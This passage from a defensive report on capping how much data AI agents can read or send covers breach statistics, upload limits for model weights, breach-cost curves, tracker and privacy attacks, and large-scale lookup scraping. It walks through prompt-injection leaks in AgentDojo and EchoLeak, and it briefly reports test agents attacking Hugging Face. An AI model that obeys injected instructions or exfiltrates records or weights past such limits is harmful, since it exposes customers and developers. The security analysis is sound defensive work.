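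| Mandiant | Median, all cases | 14 | 67,700 |
| Ponemon Institute | Average, insider incidents | 67 | 308,000 |
| Mandiant | Median, espionage and North Korean IT workers | 122 | 586,100 |
| Baker Donelson, on IBM's data | Average, to identify and contain | 247 | 676,000 |
| Mandiant | Average, BRICKSTORM cases | 393 | 776,000 |

The same cap would prevent between 22% and 98.5% of the loss, depending on which survey best describes the retailer. The surveys differ partly because they cover different organisations. In the Sophos sample, 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69% of the cases came from customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring. Those customers detected attacks after a median of two days, compared with five days for the others. Averages are also much more sensitive than medians to a few very long cases.

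SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) splits IBM's figure of 247 days into 183 to identify a breach and 64 to contain it. An operator of agents might be able to avoid the containment period. Containing a human intruder can mean searching a whole network for back doors, but the retailer can stop a hijacked agent by withdrawing its database access. If it did so on the day of discovery, the expected loss would fall from 676,000 to about 597,000, which is still most of the database.

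The Ponemon figures also allow a rough check of the exponential assumption. If containment times were exponential with an average of 67 days, organisations would contain about 36% of incidents within 30 days, but they contained only 13%. Early containment is therefore rarer than the exponential assumption implies, so 308,000 is probably a little low. It can't be far too low, because the expected loss is at most B + rτ, here 322,100, for any distribution with that average. "Time to contain" may also mean the time after discovery, in which case the true T would be longer.

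Some of these figures probably overstate how long a data theft lasts, because they count from the break-in. Human intruders spend days exploring a network before they take anything. In the Sophos cases, data left the network 78.83 hours after the attack began, and only 1.87 hours before someone detected it. With a T of 1.87 hours, the retailer would lose fewer than 900 records. But a hijacked agent doesn't need to explore first, since it already has access to the database and can start reading within seconds of the injected instruction.

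The short detection times may also be too optimistic when a cap slows the attacker. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, and in 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. Criminals who want a ransom announce themselves when they have finished. If a cap makes copying take 208 days, they have a reason to stay quiet for that long, and the victim no longer gets an early warning from the ransom note.

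None of these surveys measures detection times for hijacked agents. Insider incidents are probably the closest match, because an insider also has valid access and a legitimate reason to read some of the data. The incidents in Ponemon's sample roughly match the three ways an agent can go wrong, with 53% coming from negligence, 27% from malicious insiders and 20% from outsiders using stolen credentials. Organisations also seem to monitor agents poorly. Baker Donelson reports that in IBM's study, 46% of organisations secured the machine accounts in their AI workflows, and 36% of those organisations, or about one in six overall, monitored how the accounts behaved.

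The fastest attackers took 72 minutes to get from first access to moving data out, a quarter of the time they had needed a year earlier, according to Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on more than 750 incidents. In that time, a capped agent could read 740 of the retailer's records. The investigators also found that the evidence of an attack was often in the logs at the time, but staff had to piece it together from several systems. A read meter would help because it puts each agent's total in one place.

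Sophos found that 78.85% of data thefts took place outside the victim's business hours. The retailer's support agent works eight hours a day, so its bucket does not need to refill outside those hours. Stopping the refill then reduces it from 4,800 records a day to 1,600, and the expected loss at 90 days from 390,000 records to about 144,000, without affecting daytime work. Mandiant points out that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short to reconstruct a theft that lasted 393 days, and that a company without evidence may have to assume and disclose the worst case. A cap limits that worst case even when the logs are gone. If the retailer knows that the agent was hijacked no more than 30 days ago and that the cap was in force throughout, then under the original settings the attacker has at most 144,500 records.

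### Sending limits for model weights

The same formula applies to a sending limit, with bytes sent in place of records read. AI developers use these limits to protect model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 Redwood Research essay by Ryan Greenblatt, argues for a cap on uploads. Model weights are enormous compared with most data that companies want to protect, such as emails or source code, and with the text that a model writes for its users. A developer could therefore limit the total data leaving its data centre to less than the size of the weights and still serve its customers. Even an attacker who controlled every computer inside would then be unable to send the whole model out over the network.

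The argument depends on how much text a model produces over its lifetime. Greenblatt reasoned that a developer's best model would probably not generate vastly more text than it was trained on, because a developer with that much demand would do better to spend more on training. Under the scaling rules he used, a model has about one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text. He expected total output to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model, but possibly much closer to its size.

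To reduce the output further, Greenblatt proposed compressing it with a second, weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. Copies of the weaker model run inside and outside the protected area. For each word, the system uses arithmetic coding to send only the information that the weaker model failed to predict, so predictable words add almost no data. Greenblatt thought it plausible that this could shrink text about a hundredfold, to 0.1 bits per token. He gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody steals the weights without physically entering the building, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence.

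*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such compression can go. The table applies its results to a hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte parameters, so its weights take up 1 TB. The model writes 20 trillion tokens in its lifetime, as many as it would have been trained on under Greenblatt's rule.

| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original | Total output |
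|---|---|---|
| No compression, about 17 bits per token | 1 | 42 TB |
| Exact text, coded with a small model adapted to the topic | 0.09 | 3.7 TB |
| Short rewrite of the answer, then coding | 0.039 | 1.6 TB |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.0037 | 25 to 150 GB |

The ratio for exact text comes from user conversations and the others from mathematics, science and programming problems, so they aren't strictly comparable. Exact compression by a factor of 11 falls well short of the hundredfold that Greenblatt hoped for, and the invented model's compressed output would still be almost four times the size of its weights. Compression may still help because, as Greenblatt pointed out, an attacker can't use all of the outgoing traffic without customers noticing that their answers have stopped arriving or turned strange. To steal this model, the attacker would have to take over about 27% of its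 total output, compared with 2.4% without compression.

Only the last method brings the output far below the size of the weights. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. A large model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. The large model's side can compute Haiku's questions itself, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave the protected area. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, the method recovered between 7% and 72% of the correct answers, depending on the benchmark.

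Much of that gain had little to do with Opus. On one set of school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 23.3% with Opus's answers and 19.1% when it answered its own questions. Opus was also given the correct solution, which it would not have in real use. So for now, a developer could use the method for some requests but would have to send most answers in a longer form.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that its more than 100 security measures included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". It expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to get the model's weights out before someone detected the attempt. In the formula above, this means keeping B + rT below N for any realistic T. Anthropic also noted that setting the limits required it to find out how data was leaving its systems, a side benefit that operators of read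 caps might share.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable state attackers, a level that the research institute RAND named Security Level 5. It calls for a stricter cap: hardware that limits how fast data can leave the area where the model's weights are kept. The limit should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". As shown earlier, a rate cap without detection only delays the loss, but the delay can be long enough for the model to lose much of its value. At 1 GB a day, copying a 1 TB model takes 1,000 days, and by then much better models will probably exist. The retailer's records lose their value more slowly, because most customers will still live at the same address after 208 days.

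Under the standard's limit, developers would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted disks, which may rule out training a model across several sites. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning text before its answer leaves the protected area, or sending out only a general plan that weaker models then carry out. They say the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output, and that developers need other controls where they aren't.

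### Why a sending limit does less for ordinary data

The retailer can meet that condition for its database as a whole. If the support agent sends 200 replies a day of 2 kB each, its legitimate output is 400 kB, so a sending limit of 1 MB a day would leave ample room. An attacker who wants every record in full would need 400 days to send the complete customer table under that limit, compared with 208 days under the read cap.

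But few attackers need every record in full. Suppose that 1,000 of the million customers have large balances of store credit that a thief could spend. An agent that may read everything can search the whole database for those 1,000 records and send them in 400 kB, well within one day's limit. Under the read cap, an agent that can't tell in advance which customers have large balances would see about 5,300 records in a day, and on average only five would be for customers with large balances.

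An agent can also condense what it reads. It takes one bit to record whether a customer has ever bought medical products, so an agent could send that fact about all 1,000,000 customers, in order of customer number, in 125 kB. The sending limit would allow this on the first day, but the read cap would stop the agent long before it had read every customer's records. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker can use their compression methods to fit more stolen information into each bit.

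Model weights are hard to condense in this way. They compress less well than text, although researchers are working on that, and a thief who takes a random tenth of them does not get a tenth of a working model. But AI developers also have secrets that are easy to condense. RAND notes that algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient, can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, and no bandwidth limit is low enough to prevent that.

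A read cap makes it harder to pick out the most valuable records only if the agent has to read through the records to find them. If the agent can ask the database for the 1,000 customers with the largest balances, the database searches all the records but returns only those 1,000, and a meter that counts returned rows counts only 1,000. The bucket would delay that theft by two and a half hours. Search tools create the same problem. A search for "password" in the ticket archive returns just the few tickets worth stealing, and a thief who needs only one of them will stay within almost any cap. The retailer can reduce the problem by letting the support agent look customers up only by name, email address or order number, and not sort or filter them by balance. Counting every record the database examines toward the cap would also stop such queries, but like Oracle's block limit, it would block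 ordinary searches that don't use an index.

### Secrets made large on purpose

In the bounded retrieval model, cryptographers turn the advantage of size into a provable guarantee. The defender makes a secret key far larger than necessary, say 100 GB of random data, and assumes that an intruder on the machine can get at most 50 GB out before someone discovers the intrusion. Legitimate use stays efficient because each login needs only a few small pieces of the key.

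In a simplified version, the server asks for 100 blocks of the key at random positions. An intruder who copied half of the blocks has a 50% chance of having any given requested block, and less than a one in 10^30 chance of having all 100. The full proofs also cover intruders who process the whole key on the machine and send out any summary of it, up to the size limit. Summarizing the key doesn't help them, because random data can't be compressed.

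The guarantee holds only if the defender can choose the form of the secret. The retailer could protect a login key this way, but not its customers' addresses. Each address is useful to a thief by itself, and padding the database to 100 GB wouldn't help because the agent could copy the addresses without the padding.

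## Harms that need many records and harms that need few

The loss formula counts records, but two thefts of 5,300 records can do very different damage. If one of the stolen records contains the password to the retailer's payment system, the attacker may not need the other 5,299. The benefit of a read cap therefore depends on how the damage grows with the number of records taken.

### Three shapes of harm

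Suppose an attacker takes n of N items, and losing all N would do damage D. A simple formula then covers most cases:

damage = D × (n/N)^a

The exponent a determines how the damage grows with the amount taken. If a cap reduces the amount taken from all the records to a tenth of them, the damage falls to 0.1^a of what it would have been.

| What the attacker wants | Exponent a | How the damage grows | Damage prevented by a 90% cut |
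|---|---|---|---|
| A password, or news of an unannounced merger | Close to 0 | Nearly all of it comes with the first item | Almost none |
| Customer records | About 1 | Each record adds about as much as the last | About 90% |
| Model weights | Far above 1 | Little until the attacker has almost everything | Almost all |

A read cap is least effective at protecting passwords and merger plans, because the attacker needs only a line or two of text and no workable cap is that low. The retailer can protect them better by blocking the agent's access to merger documents and by changing a password so that a stolen copy stops working.

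A cap can still make a secret harder to find. Suppose the retailer's archive holds 500,000 support tickets, 200 of which contain a working password. An agent that reads 50 tickets at random has a 2% chance of seeing at least one password. If it reads 5,300, the chance is 88%. The expected damage therefore depends on how many tickets the agent reads, unless it has a search tool that finds the right ones at once.

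When customer addresses leak, each person's risk of fraud or harassment depends little on how many others are exposed. A distinct-entity cap suits this kind of harm best. Harm is proportional to the number of records (an exponent of 1) only on average. Fifty records of people hiding from violent former partners could do more harm than 5,000 ordinary ones.

Stealing model weights does little damage until the thief has a nearly complete copy. A cap therefore prevents nearly all of the damage if it is below the size of the smallest useful copy, and almost none if it is above. That copy may be much smaller than the original, since a thief might accept a version with rounded numbers that works slightly less well. Agents that run or test a model may also have to load all its weights, so developers limit how much data agents can send rather than how much they can read.

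### What a breach costs the company

The best data on how damage grows with the number of records comes from studies of what companies pay after a breach. The Ponemon Institute has long published an average cost per record, calculated by dividing the total losses in its sample by the total number of records. Anyone who multiplies that average by a record count to estimate a loss is assuming that losses grow in direct proportion to the number of records.

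In *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach* (Data Driven Security, December 2014), the data analyst Jay Jacobs tested this assumption on Ponemon's own figures for 115 US breaches. The flat rate of $188 per record in the 2013 report accounted for 13% of the variation in cost, and the $201 rate in the 2014 report accounted for 2%. The newer figures seem no better. Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* applied the 2025 Ponemon rate only to breaches of the size it is meant for, and found a 74% chance that the error would be larger than the estimate.

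Jacobs then fitted a curve in which cost is proportional to the number of records raised to an exponent. The best-fitting exponent was 0.758, and the curve accounted for 51% of the variation. On this curve, a company that loses 90% fewer records saves about 83% of the cost (1 − 0.1^0.758). The saving ranges from 76% to 87% within the exponent's margin of error.

Jacobs fitted a straight line to the 2013 data that, unlike the curve, separates a fixed cost of $2.33 million for any breach from a cost of $107 per record. On that line, cutting a breach from 100,000 records to 10,000 saves 74%, but cutting it from 10,000 to 1,000 saves only 28%, because most of the remaining cost is fixed. Jacobs advised readers to treat all these models with skepticism. Even the best one was off by an average of $2.4 million per breach.

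Newer studies use a larger database of publicly reported incidents, from the company Advisen, and find much smaller exponents. Jorion and Freund (2023), in *The True Cost of a Data Breach*, analysed 1,101 breaches and obtained an exponent of 0.32, which means that losing 90% fewer records cuts the cost by only about half. When they applied Jacobs's formula to the same breaches, it accounted for just 13% of the variation. They also report that cost has come to depend less on record count over the years, but their more detailed models don't clearly support that trend, since the exponent is 0.279 for breaches before 2019 and 0.307 for later ones.

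Theriot and Gowan (2023), in *Does Decomposing Losses Improve Our Understanding of the Financial Impact*, split the cost of a data breach into three parts. The cost of the first response, which includes investigating the breach and fixing the weakness, depends most on the number of records, with an exponent of about 0.50. The exponent is about 0.21 for fines and court judgments and about 0.26 for later costs such as lawsuits and settlements. Two of their examples show how weak the link between fines and volume can be. The University of Rochester Medical Center paid $3 million over 537 patient records, or about $5,600 per record, while the health insurer Anthem paid the US health department $16 million over a breach of 82 million records, or about 20 cents per record.

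Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2022* (2022) gives a breach of a million records a 23.8% chance of costing at least $10 million, compared with 16.5% for 100,000 records and 10.8% for 10,000. The costs in its table follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so one can calculate the median cost for each size of breach. The median halves with each tenfold drop in records, which means it is proportional to the number of records raised to the power of 0.30. An earlier version of the table, in Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20* (2020), gives the same exponent and includes breaches of only 100 records, which still have a 17.8% chance of costing at least $1 million.

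| Source | Type of cost | Exponent | Cost saved by losing 90% fewer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Driven Security | Total | 0.76 | 83% |
| Theriot and Gowan | First response | 0.50 | 68% |
| Jorion and Freund | Total | 0.32 | 52% |
| Cyentia Institute (2022) | Total, median | 0.30 | 50% |
| Theriot and Gowan | Later response | 0.26 | 44% |
| Theriot and Gowan | Fines and judgments | 0.21 | 39% |

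The gap between 0.76 and 0.3 probably comes from differences in the data. Ponemon interviews companies about their costs and leaves out breaches above roughly 100,000 records. Advisen collects whatever becomes public, which is very incomplete. In Jorion and Freund's data, only 1.8% of the cases with a known record count also had a known cost. A small breach is more likely to have a published cost if it led to a lawsuit or a fine, so the small breaches in the sample are probably unusually expensive. That would make the 0.3 exponent too low and the true saving somewhat larger than half.

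These studies also compare different breaches at different companies. None measured the effect of using a cap to make a breach smaller, so the percentages are rough guides to a cap's value. The dollar amounts are also out of date. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) found that the median loss per incident rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million over about 15 years, although losses among retailers fell sharply.

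For the retailer, the rate cap described earlier, with detection after a day on average, cut the expected loss from 1,000,000 records to about 5,300. If the cost of a breach grows with the number of records raised to the power 0.3, this reduces the cost by about 79%. With Jacobs's exponent, the reduction is 98%. To reduce the cost by 90% at an exponent of 0.3, the retailer would have to cut the number of records lost by a factor of more than 2,000.

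But the company's costs don't include most of the harm to its customers. A 90% cut in records spares 900,000 of the million customers, even if the retailer still pays half of what it would have paid. A retailer that considered only its own costs would therefore tend to set its cap too high.

### Agent incidents and tests, by the data they needed

In tests and incidents involving agents, the data taken ranges from a few details about one person to bulk exports from hundreds of companies. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) covers the smallest kind of theft. The study used the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests. In the banking part, an agent carries out 16 tasks for a fictitious bank customer. The researchers planted a message in the data the agent reads, with an instruction to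 email some of the customer's details to an attacker before finishing its task. They wrote four versions, each for a different combination of the password and other details, such as the account balance and address.

Most of the six models tested leaked something in about 20% of attacks, and the worst did so in 40%. The rate depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. When the message didn't mention a password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of cases. When the message asked only for the password, five of the six models never complied. Some models did reveal the password when the message also asked for two other details.

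On an expanded set of 48 banking tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 15% of the time on average. Tasks that involved looking up account information or authorising access were more vulnerable than payments. Two defences had stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks, but none did so on the larger set. All the models are old by now, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The amount of data involved is more informative, since the attacker wanted at most three details, which the agent had already seen while doing its job. Even a well-set read cap would not have prevented any of these leaks.

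EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, required the agent to read only a little more. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and files. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. When Copilot later retrieved that email to answer an ordinary question, the instructions made it put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address that the employee's browser loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

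An attacker using EchoLeak could take only what fitted into Copilot's context for a single answer. The attacker didn't need to know in advance what was valuable or where it was, because the model chose what to take. A tighter limit on retrieved documents would have left Copilot with fewer secrets to choose from, but also with less material for its ordinary answers.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that agents OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A limited set of internal datasets and several credentials were enough to cause the harm described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

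The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 involved far more data. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, and many users had connected it to their customer databases at Salesforce. Attackers stole the access tokens for these connections and exported data in bulk. Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that they then searched the exports for credentials such as passwords and cloud access keys. More than 700 organisations may have been affected. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data.

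The stolen tokens gave the attackers the same access that Drift's agent had, so they didn't need to hijack its language model. A cap enforced at Salesforce on each connection would have applied to them too, but a limit in the chat software would not have.

The thefts also show that a cap can help even when an attacker wants to keep very little data. A working cloud key is only a few dozen characters long and can give access to another system. But the attackers didn't know which support tickets contained keys, so they copied everything and searched it afterwards. A low cap on exports would have made this much less productive, unless they could search for keys inside Salesforce.

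### Working out a salary from permitted totals

An agent that may ask only for statistics can steal a fact about one person without reading any individual record, by combining several harmless-looking answers. Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz described a general way to do this in *The Tracker* (1979).

Suppose the retailer gives a reporting agent access to the payroll of a small branch with ten employees. The agent may ask for the total salary of any group, but the database refuses groups of fewer than two people or more than eight. The upper limit prevents the agent from working out one person's salary by subtracting the total for the other nine from the total for all ten. The salaries, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

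| Department | Full-time | Part-time |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 52, 48 | 27, 25 |
| Warehouse | 41, 43 | 22, 20, 21 |
| Legal | 96 | None |

An attacker who has hijacked an agent wants the salary of the branch's only lawyer. The database rejects a direct query about the legal department because the department has only one member. So the agent sends four other queries, all of which the rules allow.

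| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time staff | 5 | 115 |
| Full-time staff | 5 | 280 |
| Everyone who is in the legal department or part-time | 6 | 211 |
| Everyone who is in the legal department or full-time | 5 | 280 |

The first two answers add up to 395, the total for the whole branch. The last two add up to 491 because they include the lawyer twice and every other employee once. The difference, 491 − 395 = 96, is the lawyer's salary.

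Denning, Denning and Schwartz call a group like "part-time staff" a tracker. The attacker uses it to pad out a group that is too small to query, then subtracts the padding. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the lawyer works full-time, and can use the same tracker for any other employee whom a description singles out.

If n is the number of people in the table and k the smallest permitted group, a general tracker must contain between 2k and n − 2k people. Combining it with the target's group then never produces a forbidden group. Here the tracker must contain four to six people, so the five part-time staff qualify. Such a tracker can exist whenever k is no more than a quarter of the table. To rule it out, the retailer would have to refuse every question about fewer than three of the ten employees, or fewer than 2,501 in a company of 10,000, which would prevent most useful statistics.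 Denning, Denning and Schwartz also found a variant that works against somewhat larger minimum group sizes.

A read cap is badly suited to stopping this. The four answers take up four rows, far below a limit of 50. If the meter instead counts the employees behind each answer, it records all ten, but it would record the same ten for a legitimate question about the branch's payroll. The agents in Wu's pilot extracted the largest expense in a similar way.

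### How many inexact answers reveal a whole table

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that making each answer slightly wrong isn't enough to protect the data if an attacker can ask many questions.

An attacker might query a database that holds one yes-or-no fact about each person, such as whether they have ever bought medical products. For any group the attacker names, the database reports how many members have a "yes", with an error of at most E. The attacker looks for a list of guesses, one for each person, that agrees with every answer to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true list agrees with every answer to within E.

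Any list that passes this test must be nearly correct. The people it wrongly marks as "yes" form a group whose true count is zero, so the database's answer for that group was at most E. The guessed count equals the group's size and must be within E of that answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 2E people as "no". The attacker is therefore wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 20, at least 920 guesses are correct.

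This version of the attack isn't practical, since 1,000 people can form 2^1000 groups. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that, for a table of n people, roughly n × (log n)² questions about random groups reveal almost the whole table, provided that the errors are much smaller than √n. Later researchers reduced the number to about n. For the retailer's million customers, √n is 1,000, so even errors of a few dozen per answer would offer little protection against a patient attacker.

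A cap on queries helps here. At 100 queries an hour, a million queries take more than a year. But reconstructing a table of 1,000 employees takes only ten hours, and an attacker targeting one person may need only a few answers. The retailer can make both attacks harder by offering a fixed list of reports, because reconstruction depends on choosing the groups freely.

### Budgets for what answers reveal

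Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, measures how much an answer can reveal about any one person. The database adds random noise to each answer. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. For any set S of possible answers, the system must satisfy

Pr[the answer from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the answer from D′ is in S]

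and the same with D and D′ exchanged. If ε is small, almost any answer is about as likely with the person's real data as without it, so the answer says little about that person. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain customer has bought medical products. An answer with ε = 0.5 can raise that to at most 62%.

The values of ε add up. Four answers at 0.5 each total 2, and together they could raise the attacker's confidence in a guess from 50% to as much as 88%. The operator therefore sets a maximum total, called the privacy budget, and the system stops answering when the agent reaches it. This also prevents the agent from averaging out the noise by repeating a question, because every answer counts toward the total. Agents that could pool their answers have to share a budget, just as they have to share a read cap.

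In the payroll example, suppose no salary exceeds $100,000. To answer a question about total salary at ε = 0.5, a standard method adds noise with a typical size (standard deviation) of about $283,000. The lawyer's salary would then appear as $96,000 plus or minus about $566,000, which is useless to the attacker, but the branch's true payroll of $395,000 would be almost as hard to estimate.

The noise depends on the largest possible salary, not the number of employees, so it matters much less in a large table. For a company with 10,000 employees and a payroll of $400 million, an error of $283,000 is less than 0.1%. The tracker would still fail, because the noise remains several times larger than any one salary.

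A privacy budget limits how much one person's data can change the answers, which can't be measured by counting the rows returned or the records used. The total salary of 10,000 employees is one row drawn from 10,000 records, yet it may reveal very little about any of them. Two exact totals take only two rows, but if they cover the same people except for one employee, subtracting them gives that employee's salary to the dollar.

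The retailer can't replace its read cap with a privacy budget, because the support agent needs exact records. An address with random errors is useless for a delivery, and no finite value of ε allows releasing the correct one. The retailer could give the support agent exact lookups under a distinct-entity cap, and give the reporting agent only noisy totals under a privacy budget. An agent with both kinds of access could look up the values that the noise was meant to hide.

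A privacy budget also doesn't protect secrets about the business as a whole. A competitor could learn almost exactly what share of the retailer's customers buy baby products from a noisy total over a million customers. A read cap is little better, because a random sample of 1,000 records, which the support agent normally reads in one day, gives the share to within about three percentage points. If that figure is sensitive, the retailer has to keep the purchase data from the agent.

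## Measured effects of caps on bulk extraction

Most of the figures so far are calculated, but people have also tried to copy whole collections, with or without hitting a limit. WhatsApp is the most informative case because it had no effective limit on looking up strangers' accounts until 2025 and then introduced a distinct-entity cap.

### WhatsApp without an effective limit

WhatsApp users can let the app send the phone numbers in their address book to the company's servers, which return the ones that have accounts. The same feature will also check made-up numbers.

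Gegenhuber and colleagues used it to look for every account in the world. Their program generated 646 billion plausible mobile numbers for 245 countries from number formats that Google publishes. Of these, 511 billion were in Austria, where mobile numbers can have seven to 13 digits. The team limited Austria and Indonesia to the number ranges that people mostly use, which left about 63 billion numbers. They tested all of them between December 2024 and April 2025 and found 3.5 billion accounts, or one for every 18 numbers.

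The researchers made no effort to hide, sending every query from one university server and the same five accounts. Each session checked about 7,000 phone numbers a second, so five sessions could test 126 million an hour and finish the list in three weeks. WhatsApp never blocked the server, and it temporarily banned an account only once, after what the researchers describe as an error on their side. They also downloaded 77 million profile pictures within a few hours.

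No one at WhatsApp stepped in either. The researchers had warned Meta, WhatsApp's owner, in September 2024 that the servers had little or no rate limiting, and they reported the risk of mass lookups twice in the spring of 2025. In July the same server could still carry out mass lookups. Meta began working with the researchers at the end of August, a few days before they planned to publish. In the loss formula, r was so high and T so long that only N, the number of existing accounts, limited the loss.

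### The lifetime limit

WhatsApp now limits how many different accounts a user can look up over the lifetime of their account. It tracks this number with approximate counters like the sketch described earlier, and feeds the counts to machine-learning models that pick out likely scrapers and give them tighter limits. Separate limits apply to public profile pictures and status lines. Gegenhuber and colleagues supplied their test code, helped WhatsApp repeat the tests, and confirmed that the measures were working by early October 2025.

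WhatsApp decided against simply limiting queries because a strict limit on their number or rate would disrupt normal use. It would treat someone who keeps checking the same contacts like someone who looks up many different people. For example, an app that checks its user's 300 contacts once a day makes 109,500 lookups a year, but of only 300 accounts. A yearly limit on lookups would have to be at least 109,500 to avoid blocking this user, and a scraper could use all of them on different people. A limit on distinct accounts could be a hundred times lower and still leave the user plenty of room.

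This is probably the best practical evidence for distinct-entity caps, but the retest showed only that the countermeasures worked against the researchers' method. It didn't measure how many accounts one user can still look up, and the published description of the fix doesn't give the limit. WhatsApp also changed its rate limits and added the detection models, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the lifetime limit. There is also no figure for how many legitimate users were blocked, which could matter because about 9% of accounts are business accounts, and a business may have far more contacts than a private person.

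Even with a generous lifetime limit of 1,000,000 distinct accounts for each of its five accounts, this team could have found at most 5 million, a reduction of 99.9%. An attacker with 3,500 accounts could still have found all 3.5 billion. If the limit also counted numbers with no account, the attacker would need about 63,000 accounts, because 17 of every 18 guesses fail. The retailer should therefore also count failed lookups, such as wrong guesses at an order number.

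### Earlier tests of messengers

Hagen, Weinert and colleagues had already examined WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram in *All the Numbers are US* (2021). They checked 10% of US mobile numbers on WhatsApp and 100% on Signal, so Signal's limits at the time allowed testing of every mobile number in a large country. Gegenhuber and colleagues compare their own results with that study and with a 2012 test by Schrittwieser and colleagues.

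| WhatsApp test | Numbers tested | Accounts found | Time | Numbers per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2012 | 10 million | 21,095 | Under 2.5 hours | More than 1,100 |
| Hagen and colleagues, 2021 | 50.5 million | 5 million | 34 days | 17 |
| Gegenhuber and colleagues, 2025 | 63 billion | 3.5 billion | 21 days at full speed | 35,000 |

At the speed of the 2021 test, checking the list of 63 billion numbers would have taken 116 years. Much of the difference in speed probably comes from Gegenhuber's team bypassing the official app, which Hagen's team used.

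After the 2021 study, Signal reduced the number of lookups it allows, and WhatsApp improved its detection of large-scale attacks. Less than four years later, WhatsApp failed to stop a crawl from a single server that ran about 2,000 times as fast as the study's. This is a reason to prefer a firm limit on total lookups over detection alone.

### Systems that answer from a document store

Many agents find documents with a search tool instead of looking up records one by one. The tool compares a question with the documents in a store and passes the closest matches to the model, which uses them to write its answer. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Someone who asks enough different questions can copy the store.

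Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six ways of doing this on four stores, which held medical questions and answers, emails from the energy company Enron, text from the Harry Potter books and Pokémon encyclopedia entries. Their main measure for the search stage is the share of retrieved documents that are both new and wanted:

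share = different wanted documents retrieved / all documents retrieved, including repeats

If an attacker runs 100 searches that return five documents each, the attacker gets 500 results. If 150 of those are different documents that the attacker wants, the useful share is 30%, and the other 350 results are repeats or irrelevant.

Without defences, the weakest method, which searched with random sentences, averaged 11.7% across the four stores, and the strongest averaged 60.9%. When Qi and colleagues also made each search differ from the previous ones, every method improved, and the highest average rose to 71.8%.

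If a cap allows q searches that each return k results, an attacker can get roughly s × q × k documents, where s is the share given by the measure. Earlier studies of such attacks used between 2 and 20 results per search, and Qi and colleagues used 200 searches when they compared the methods' costs.

| Searches allowed | Results per search | Maximum exposed | Exposed at 11.7% | Exposed at 60.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
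| 10 | 5 | 50 | 6 | 30 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 117 | 609 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 468 | 2,436 |

An operator should plan for the maximum, because the share exposed varies. The first few searches return few repeats, so ten of them might well expose nearly all 50 documents. Later searches increasingly return documents the attacker already has. The share also depends on the size of the store. The Pokémon store has about 1,300 entries, so no method could extract 2,436 documents from it.

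Under a limit on searches, the strongest method gets five times as many documents as the weakest. A limit on distinct documents would remove that advantage, since neither method could get more than 50. At five results per search, copying the retailer's archive of 500,000 support tickets would take 100,000 searches if every result were a new ticket, and about 164,000 if 60.9% were new.

These are calculations, because Qi and colleagues didn't test a volume cap. The best defence at the search stage was a relevance threshold, which withholds documents that don't match the question closely enough. It cut the strongest method's average from 60.9% to 24.0%. But the average for a method that asks natural-sounding questions rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, probably because the threshold removed repeats and irrelevant results, leaving fewer documents to divide by. Much stricter thresholds brought nearly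 every method close to zero, but also withheld many documents that legitimate users needed. A volume cap would count natural-sounding questions like any others.

The share of documents retrieved may overstate what an outsider learns from a chatbot, because the model doesn't necessarily repeat what the search tool gives it. Natural-sounding questions mostly produced paraphrases. But a hijacked agent with an email tool can send the documents themselves, so for agents it is safer to limit the number retrieved.

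### Theft from an agent's memory

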